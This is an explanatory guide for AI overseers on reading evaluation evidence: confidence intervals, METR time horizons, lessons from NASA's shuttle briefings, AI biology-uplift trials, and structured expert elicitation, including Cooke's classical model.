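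A wide interval can still support a decision. Even at a 7% success rate, an attacker with ten tries would have about an even chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). A company with a network like AISI's undefended one should therefore tighten its security wherever the true rate lies in the interval.

These intervals cover only random variation between attempts, and they are valid only if the attempts were independent and the set-up stayed the same. Active defenders, a larger computing budget or a better version of the model could each move the success rate outside the interval.

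### METR's time horizon

METR's *time horizon* is a widely quoted measure of AI progress that is often misunderstood. Like AISI's horizon for cyber tasks, it measures the length of a task by how long the work takes a human, but METR's headline figure is the length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, not 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

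In the version METR used for most of 2026, there were 228 tasks. METR paid professionals to attempt them against the clock, typically about four attempts per task, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. The model then made about six attempts at each task. To turn the results into one number, METR fitted a curve relating the model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

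Here α reflects how able the model is, and β how much its odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂(*t*) = α/β. With invented values of α = 4.8 and β = 0.6, and time in minutes, the horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. The same model's horizon at 80% success would be only about 52 minutes, so a quoted horizon means little without its success rate.

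METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's researchers got the interval by recalculating the horizon many times, each time with a different random selection from the task set. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the measure's main authors wrote that "we mean those error bars" and that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

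The top of the interval was so high because the test had few long tasks. When a model passes most of the hardest tasks in a test, the results can't show whether it could handle slightly harder tasks or much harder ones. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from over four times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Within weeks, the interval was wide again for a stronger model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, but still concluded that forecasts made in January had been much too low.

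### Common misreadings

A "time horizon" measures the difficulty of the work by how many hours it would take a person. It doesn't measure how long a model can work by itself, though people may read the name that way. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person would.

A model with a two-hour horizon may reliably do some two-hour tasks and reliably fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives it the same two-hour job every day may therefore see it succeed every time or fail every time.

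Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR found them fairly similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen. METR's software tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they come with full instructions and a clear test of success. The human times are for people new to the project, such as freelancers, and an employee who knows the company's systems might be much quicker. Some work is worth handing to a machine only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a 50% horizon gives little idea of how a model would do at that level.

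Tenfold increases in time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their statistical method also predicted the AI models' successes better than METR's did. They did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

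### What the error bars leave out

METR's interval mainly covers the uncertainty from which tasks happened to be in the set. METR calculates it as if the human times were exact. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR lacked usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Usable timings were scarcest among the long tasks that matter most for new models, where METR had timed people on only 5 of 31.

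*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much METR's time horizons depend on its measurements of how long tasks take people. Allowing for random uncertainty in the human times made the intervals around the horizons 14% wider. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the timings, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A five-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 2 to 11.5 hours, before counting any other source of error.

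Estimates also depend on the statistical method. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

The trend is much more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler's estimates of the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. METR may, for instance, have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, but ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data.

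### Where the measure stands in late 2026

By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

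The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It doesn't explain how the two findings fit together, so an overseer who cares about this point should read METR's own post.

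Both articles also say that METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months. The original 2025 paper gave a long-run figure of six to seven months, as its co-author wrote in the note for METR. Four months is closer to the pace since late 2024.

Critics object most to how people use the chart. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Those extrapolations convert scores on a different index into METR-style hours, so the gap doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has also said that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original set. A director who hears that AI can do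 "a week's work" should ask who would take a week to do that work, how often the model succeeded, and whether anyone has tried it on the company's own projects.

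## Questioning a technical briefing

Many overseers first learn of a finding in a meeting, where someone explains in a few minutes what took others weeks to work out. They can't reread a spoken sentence, and they may not know which doubts the speaker has left out. Two of the best-documented examples of such briefings going wrong come from NASA, because official investigators published the slides, transcripts and testimony after the agency lost two space shuttles.

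### Challenger: 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000

On January 28, 1986, rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of the shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission of inquiry and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew near 1 in 100, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

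The engineers also disagreed with each other. Those at Rocketdyne, which made the shuttle's main engines, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the engines would cause a failure. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA said 1 or 2 in 100. A manager who told a meeting what "the engineers" thought could honestly have given any of these figures.

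NASA defended its low figure in one document by reasoning that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The same question is worth asking an AI developer who says that its safeguards stop 99.9% of dangerous requests, since the number could be a measurement or a target. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had more sensibly counted past failures. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care might bring this below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

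Managers could point out that all 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely. But if the true risk was 1 in 100, 24 flights in a row would still return safely about 79% of the time (0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79), so the record was weak evidence for either side. The full history of 135 flights is stronger evidence. NASA lost two shuttles, and if the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been roughly one in a million.

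Officials also treated warning signs as reassurance. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which a test ring had failed, and they called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant nobody fully understood the joint. A developer who reports that a model scored well below a danger threshold may be making the same mistake if the model's designers had expected it not to show the behaviour at all.

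The people who approved the Challenger launch never heard the strongest objections to it. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, they didn't know that Thiokol, which made the boosters, had first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, or that Thiokol's engineers still objected after their managers reversed that advice.

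Even people on the same telephone call understood it differently. Judson Lovingood, a deputy project manager, heard Thiokol recommend a delay. Stanley Reinartz, the project manager, heard Thiokol raise "some questions and issues" and decided not to tell the next level of management. Either of them could have cleared this up by asking Thiokol, "Are you recommending that we delay?"

### Columbia: what the slide hid

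On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia 82 seconds after launch. The shuttle broke up on its way home on February 1, killing its crew of seven. While the shuttle was in orbit, a team of engineers had estimated the damage to its heat-resistant tiles with a computer model called Crater and presented the results in slides. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reprinted one of these slides with a critique by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information.

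| On the slide | What a manager needed to know |
|---|---|
| The title, "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" | "Conservatism" described the choice of test models, so the title didn't mean that the damage would be small |
| The bottom line, which gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches "vs 3 cu in for test" | The foam was 640 times as large as the pieces behind the model, which might therefore be useless here |
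| "Significant" or "significantly", five times | The word covered everything from a measurable effect in a test to damage that could kill the crew |
| "It is possible at sufficient mass and velocity" | "It" meant damage to the tiles |

The slide gave both volumes but left readers to work out the ratio. (Later analysis put it nearer 400.) Its six levels of headings and bullet points also made the most important fact look like the least important.

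Mission managers didn't see the slides. An hour after the engineers' 40-minute briefing began, a manager named Don McCormack summarised it for the mission's management team in about three minutes. Before he spoke, another official had told the meeting that the crew knew there were "no concerns" about the foam.

McCormack did say that one case was unfinished and that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, where it had hit and at what angle. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, restated this as no burn-through and therefore no catastrophic damage, only some tiles to replace. McCormack agreed, adding that the engineers saw no safety problem "yet in anything that we've looked at". Ham left out that qualification in her next restatement. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes didn't mention the foam.

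One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, emailed two days later that Ham had probably got the impression that the analysis was finished. McCormack corrected this at the next meeting. But by then the team had completed the last case and again found no danger to the flight, so the correction changed nothing.

### Was the slide to blame?

Tufte thought slides were the wrong tool for this kind of work. He wrote in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports* that the Columbia board and a later review group had both found PowerPoint inappropriate for engineering reports. The board's own wording was a little milder, calling NASA's habit of replacing technical papers with slides an illustration of "problematic methods of technical communication".

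Don Norman, who writes about design, disputed Tufte's reading in *In Defense of PowerPoint*. He agreed that the slide was very bad, but argued that the real error was the experts' conclusion. They had considered the size of the foam and decided that it didn't matter, so they put it in small type. The small type looks like a buried warning only to people who know what happened next. IEEE ProComm's *Engineering by PowerPoint* (2019) also defends the software, describing how the firm Communication Partners rewrote the slide in PowerPoint to state clearly that the tests were insufficient to judge the shuttle's safety.

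Norman is right that the engineers were not hiding anything. A better slide might not have saved the crew, because the foam had broken a panel on the front edge of the wing and the briefing was mostly about tiles. But the managers were the last people who could challenge the experts' conclusion, and to do that they needed a fact that appeared in small type, that the tests used 3 cubic inches of foam, compared with 1,920 in the case they were judging. Someone with no training in engineering can ask whether such small tests are a good guide to the damage from a much larger piece. Norman and Tufte agree on the most practical point, that detailed evidence belongs in a document people can study at their own pace, which for Norman means a handout instead of a slide.

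Banks have an international standard for briefing their boards on risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for bank regulators, published its *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (BCBS 239) in 2013. Under these principles, risk reports should match the underlying data, cover all the important risks and be clear enough for their readers to act on. The more a report condenses its figures, the more it should explain in words. The board must decide what information it needs and tell senior managers when reports fall short.

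Compliance has been poor. In 2023 the Committee reported that only 2 of the 31 large banks it had assessed fully met every principle, although the first deadline was January 2016. Old and fragmented computer systems caused much of the trouble, and they matter less when a board asks about a single AI test. Still, an overseer shouldn't assume that people follow a reporting standard just because it exists.

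### Live demonstrations

A demonstration can be more persuasive than any document. A board that watches a model break into a test network learns that the model can do it, provided nobody staged it, but learns very little about how often it would succeed. After one success in one attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

The presenter may also have chosen what to show. A model that succeeds in only 5% of attempts will probably succeed at least once in 20 tries, and a recording of that success will look flawless. A failed demonstration is just as hard to interpret, since a model that usually succeeds can still fail during a demonstration.

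How much a model's success rate matters depends on the decision. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed may need only one success, so a single honest demonstration of a dangerous capability can justify precautions. A hospital that wants a model to check prescriptions needs to know how often the model is wrong, which a single demonstration cannot show.

Even a model that nearly always succeeds may not be consistent enough for some jobs. If a model had a 97% chance of being right on each try, independent of the other tries, it would get five in a row right only about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). But real failures often cluster on particular tasks, as GPT-5's did in METR's tests, so only repeated tries can show how consistent a model is.

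An overseer who plans to rely on a model thousands of times a day should ask for two scores. The first is how often the model is right on a single try. The second is the share of questions it answers correctly every time, both when the question is repeated and when it is reworded.

Before giving a demonstration much weight, an overseer can ask how many times the presenters tried it beforehand, how many of those attempts failed, and whether anyone helped the model. It is even better for the overseer to pick the task, from a list the presenters haven't rehearsed, and ask them to run it ten times.

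### What is claimed, what was tested, and do they match?

The first three questions below, for judging a claim about an AI system, come from *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The other three draw out information that a briefing often omits.

1. What exactly is the claim? Which model can do what, for whom and under what conditions?
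2. What did the testers actually test? What did they compare it with, and what counted as success?
3. Do the claim and the test match? What else would have to be true for the claim to follow?
4. How large or small could the true effect be, given this much data?
5. What made success easier in the test than in real life, and what made it harder?
6. What has changed since the test?

For the first question, Stanford HAI distinguishes what people can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract qualities such as intelligence. High accuracy in arithmetic supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but is weak evidence that it is intelligent. The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that companies often use to support much broader claims about reasoning.

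The guide is mostly about companies that claim too much, but its questions work equally well on claims that AI can't do something. Suppose an adviser tells a minister in a briefing that "AI doesn't help novices make viruses" and cites the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

The claim doesn't specify a model, a date or what counts as help. The trial tested something much narrower. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. A random half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. To succeed, participants had to complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with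 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result only partly matches the claim. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials. They did each task separately, and some tasks were simpler than the real versions. The trial therefore couldn't show whether anyone could carry out a whole project, with or without AI.

The fourth question weakens the adviser's claim the most. With only nine successes, the data were consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed before the trial had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The actual rates were so much lower that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success. "No significant difference" here means that the results leave open whether AI changed the success rate, which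 is a much weaker conclusion than that AI made no difference.

Other results from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. In the trial, 69% of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned that analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result would have had if more participants had succeeded.

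The conditions that the fifth question asks about both helped and hindered participants' use of AI. The developers' safety filters were off, which would have made help easier to get. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, couldn't study at home, and often got wrong DNA sequences from the models. Two in five never uploaded an image for the AI to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A more skilled and determined user might have got more out of the same models, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

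An overseer might also wonder whether the funding biased the study. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, and developers might welcome a finding of no effect. The Forum had a representative on the board that authorised publication, though the funders had no control over the design. But the researchers registered their plan in advance and assessed the results without knowing who had used AI, which left little room to slant the main result.

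As for the last question, the models have changed a great deal since the trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. The leading models of December 2026 may help novices much more, but the trial can't show whether they do.

A briefing could also overstate the danger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" on biology tasks done at a computer. Someone could turn this into a claim that AI makes novices four times as dangerous, but the study involved no laboratory work. An overseer could also ask how the 4.16 was calculated. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The 4.16 appears to be a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of the two accuracy rates.

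The two studies are compatible, because AI could easily help people answer biology questions much more than it helps them keep cells alive. An accurate briefing would tell the minister that mid-2025 models greatly improved novices' answers on a computer, that any benefit in the laboratory was too small or too uncertain for one trial to detect, and that neither study covers today's models.

### A procedure for the meeting

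Good questions are easier to ask when the meeting leaves room for them. The steps below respond to what went wrong at NASA.

1. Get a written text at least a day before. It should state the claim, the test, its conditions and the main doubts in full sentences, with any likelihood words given as percentages. (A later section provides a one-page format.) Slides can illustrate the text but shouldn't replace it.
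2. Have someone who ran the test in the room, or on a line that everyone can hear. Part of the discussion of the foam was inaudible to people who had joined the Columbia meeting by telephone.
3. Hear dissent first, before anyone recommends a decision and before the chair expresses a view. If nobody disagrees, ask someone to argue the other side, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board advised.
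4. Restate the claim aloud, including its conditions and the biggest doubt, and ask the tester to correct it.
5. Put the corrected version in the minutes, with any disagreement that remains.

Restating can backfire if the overseer repeats only the conclusion and checks it with someone who didn't do the analysis, as Ham did several times with McCormack's message. After a briefing on the biology trial, a minister could say, "Four of 77 people succeeded with AI and five of 76 without it. AI could still have doubled their chances, and nobody in this trial used today's models. What have I got wrong?" A junior scientist can more easily correct a minister who ends with that question than one who ends with "Right?"

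The procedure takes time, so an overseer should save it for decisions where a mistake could do serious harm. It also doesn't help when the experts all share the same mistake. On January 27, five days before Columbia broke up, an engineering manager asked Rocha and several colleagues whether they agreed that the foam posed no danger to the flight, and all of them said yes. Most of the engineers still wanted photographs of the wing, but they had given up asking after managers refused. The manager would have learned more by asking what evidence they wanted but didn't have.

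## Collecting judgements from several experts

Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up, a manager asked a group of engineers whether they all agreed. A manager who asks this learns little about how sure each engineer is. *Expert elicitation* is a structured way to get probability judgements from people with relevant knowledge. Each expert answers the same precise question in private, and the organisers decide beforehand how to combine the answers. An overseer can also see how much the experts disagree, which a single adviser can't show.

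### When to commission a panel

Hanea, Hemming and Nane write in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (2022) that practitioners elicit expert judgements when data are missing or uninformative and someone has to make a critical decision. Overseers can usually rely on a test to find out whether a model can find flaws in a bank's software. But no test can settle today whether criminals will use such a model against small banks next year, so that question is better put to a panel of experts, or to one good adviser if little depends on the answer.

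A panel can't supply new evidence. Ten experts who have all read AISI's post on Mythos still have only one set of test results among them. A panel also can't decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the overseer's job.

### From a question to a group answer

The organisers first need a question that events will settle. "Will AI soon be able to hack banks?" is too vague, because people could still disagree about the answer years later. A better version is "By June 30, 2027, will AISI publish a test in which a model takes over a simulated network while a human security team is responding?" It has a deadline and names who will provide the answer.

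When the answer is a quantity, experts usually give three numbers. They think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The outer two make a 90% range. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) advise organisers to ask questions in terms the experts already use. Testers who think in success rates should give a success rate, and the analyst can work out the number of attempts per success.

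Each expert then makes a private estimate before anyone senior has spoken. Next, the experts discuss the question, and the main benefit is often discovering that they had read it differently. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the experts clarified and revised several questions before giving the facilitator their confidential estimates. After the discussion, each expert revises their estimate, preferably in private again.

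The last step is aggregation, or combining the experts' estimates. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts think is almost certainly wrong. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call this "a very common and rather severe mistake". An analyst should average the probabilities instead. The combined forecast then puts about a 50% chance in or near each expert's range, and its 90% range runs from about 0 to 11.

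### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Three well-known procedures arrange these steps differently: Delphi, which dates from the early Cold War; SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework; and IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate".

| | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Usually anonymous and in writing | A meeting with a facilitator | A meeting or online discussion |
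| After the first private estimates | A coordinator circulates the answers and reasons, and experts revise over one or more rounds | The group discusses why its members differ | The group discusses, then each expert privately estimates again |
| Final answer | Usually the average or median of the last round | One distribution that the group agrees an impartial observer could hold | A formula combines the second estimates |
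| Main weakness | Experts may drift to the middle without good reasons | A forceful or senior member may sway the group | Discussion can still spread one person's mistake |

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested IDEA on questions about managing natural resources. The pooled answer was almost always more accurate than the individual experts' answers, and discussion improved the estimates further. IDEA is probably the best default for a board or ministry, because nobody has to agree in public and the second estimates record any disagreement. SHELF suits a group that has to defend one shared figure, and Delphi suits experts who can't meet or who would defer to a famous colleague.

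### Cooke's classical model

All three procedures can give every expert an equal say. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, which gives more weight to experts with better records. Experts first answer calibration questions. The analysts know the answers to these, or will soon know them, but the experts don't. Experts are expected to give ranges that contain the true answers about as often as their stated confidence implies, not to know the exact answers.

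Hanea and Nane think the best calibration questions are predictions in the same field that can be checked shortly after the elicitation. AI is well suited to this because testers often have results they will publish within weeks. Anyone who helps write the questions can't serve on the panel.

The calibration score measures how well an expert's stated odds match what happened. The expert's three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, and the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares *p*, the actual shares *s*, and the number of questions *N*. The analyst calculates

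*T* = 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where Σ means adding up the four bins, and an empty bin adds zero. *T* is zero if the shares match exactly, and grows as they diverge. The score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by bad luck. Analysts read it from a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom).

The information score is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains all the experts' numbers and the true answer, then extends it by 10% at each end. The score for the question is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *p* is the probability the expert gives to a bin and *r* is the share of the interval that the bin covers. The analyst then averages the scores over all the questions. An expert who spreads probability evenly across the interval scores zero.

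Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Experts who score below a cut-off on calibration get no weight. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the calibration questions.

Suppose three experts answer ten questions about unpublished AI tests. One question is how many of 100 attempts at an exercise succeeded. A answers 20, 50 and 80, B answers 10, 25 and 40, and C answers 80, 85 and 90. The true number is 35, which is inside A's and B's ranges but far below C's. The experts' numbers run from 10 to 90, so the extended interval is 2 to 98, and A's four bins cover 18, 30, 30 and 18 of its 96 points. A's information score on this question is therefore 0.1 ln(0.05/0.1875) + 0.9 ln(0.45/0.3125) ≈ 0.20. For simplicity, assume each expert's average information score over all ten questions equals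 their score on this one.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in each of the four bins | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| *T* | 1.50 | 3.56 | 15.01 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.78 |
| Product | 0.134 | 0.251 | 0.003 |
| Weight, with a cut-off of 0.05 | 35% | 65% | 0% |

C's narrow 90% ranges missed the truth on six of the ten questions, when they should have missed about once. Their narrowness didn't make up for the poor calibration because calibration scores vary much more than information scores, as *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a World Health Organization study, also points out. B gets more weight than A despite missing three times, because B's ranges were much more informative and a well-calibrated expert would have a record at least this poor about 31% of the time. Ten questions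 are too few to show that A is better calibrated than B.

The weights can change a decision. Suppose expert A gives a 30% chance that a model could defeat a bank's security team, B gives 10% and C gives 95%. The plain average is 45%, but the weighted average is 17%.

### Whether weighting beats a plain average

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises early comparisons for judging Cooke's method by its own scoring formula and on the same questions used to set the weights. Cross-validation avoids this reuse of questions. With ten calibration questions, researchers set the weights using eight, score the result on the other two, and repeat for all 45 ways of choosing the eight.

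In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) applied this test to 33 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in 26. Cooke and colleagues later extended the set to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights won in 42. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least that many by chance about once in five million times.

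Performance weighting did better overall because it gave narrower ranges, but its calibration on the test questions was slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. An overseer who mainly fears an outcome outside the stated range may therefore reasonably prefer equal weights. In one study, known as San Diego, performance weights did worse than equal weights no matter how many questions the researchers used to set them.

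These comparisons still use Cooke's own formula, and Cooke co-wrote both papers, though the data are public. The method also does better on a different measure. Colson and Cooke report an analysis of older studies in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted median in 74% of test predictions.

There is strong evidence that experts differ in skill. About three-quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. To check whether the differences were luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. The real panel's average calibration score beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, when luck alone should have produced that result in only two or three.

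Much of the benefit doesn't require weighting the experts by performance. In one American elicitation, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the correct answer was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, while the medians of the combined distributions, with or without performance weights, were close to 200. Across all the studies, the errors from averaging middle estimates were typically 1.46 times as large as those from taking the median of an equally weighted combination. They were 1.65 times as large as those from Cooke's weights, although that comparison used the same questions that had set the weights. An overseer can get most of the improvement by asking every expert for a range and having an analyst combine the ranges with equal weights and take the median.

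A newer objection, which applies particularly to AI, is that the calibration score assumes the questions are independent. Ten questions about AI tests may all depend on how fast AI is improving, so if progress suddenly speeds up, even a well-calibrated expert can score badly. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found in simulations that a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts could reject up to 68% when questions were related. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Questions for an AI panel should therefore cover separate matters, such as benchmark scores, laboratory trials, software flaws and how many people use a product.

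Performance weighting also needs an analyst who understands the statistics, and Cooke and colleagues think finding one is the hardest part. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) relays another objection, that choosing weights adds uncertainty that equal weighting avoids. A regulator with a standing panel that answers dozens of questions a year has good reason to use Cooke's method. For a single urgent decision, equal weights are usually good enough.

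### How forecasters have done on AI

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but when the Institute ran the test with SecureBio, OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists. The 0.3% figure was then outdated, because the experts' own answers suggested a risk nearer 1.5%.

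The study was still useful to policymakers because it had asked what the experts would think if the ability arrived. An overseer should ask a panel a few such conditional questions, so that its answers remain useful when the facts change.

The Institute also runs a continuing panel on AI progress, called LEAP. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. He found that the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on world politics, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

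Every row of this table except the last comes from Todd. The last comes from a separate survey about the laboratory trial with novices described in the previous section.

| Subject | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd, more bullish than most | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd, well above average | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
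| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | Over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Novices who complete three laboratory tasks with AI's help | 77 experts and superforecasters | 27% | 5% |

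The laboratory forecast erred in the opposite direction. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median virologist expected 40% of novices with AI to succeed, while the median superforecaster expected 16%. The virologists knew most about the work and were furthest from the result, though there were only 17 of them. Forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

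Todd's scorecard is limited because some of the forecasts were informal and he was partly marking his own work. Many of the misses also share one cause, which is that AI progress sped up in 2024 and forecasters didn't know whether the faster pace would last. This is Calleo's problem again, so a dozen misses in the same direction are much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than a dozen unrelated misses would be.

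### Correcting an error that everyone shares

Averaging experts' judgements reduces only the errors that differ from one expert to another. Suppose experts forecasting a benchmark score share an error of 20 points, and each also has an independent error that is typically 20 points. The typical error of an average of *n* experts is √(20² + 20²/*n*), which is about 28 points for one expert and 20.4 for 25, and adding more experts can't bring it below 20. Agreement among experts therefore doesn't show that their answer is close to the truth.

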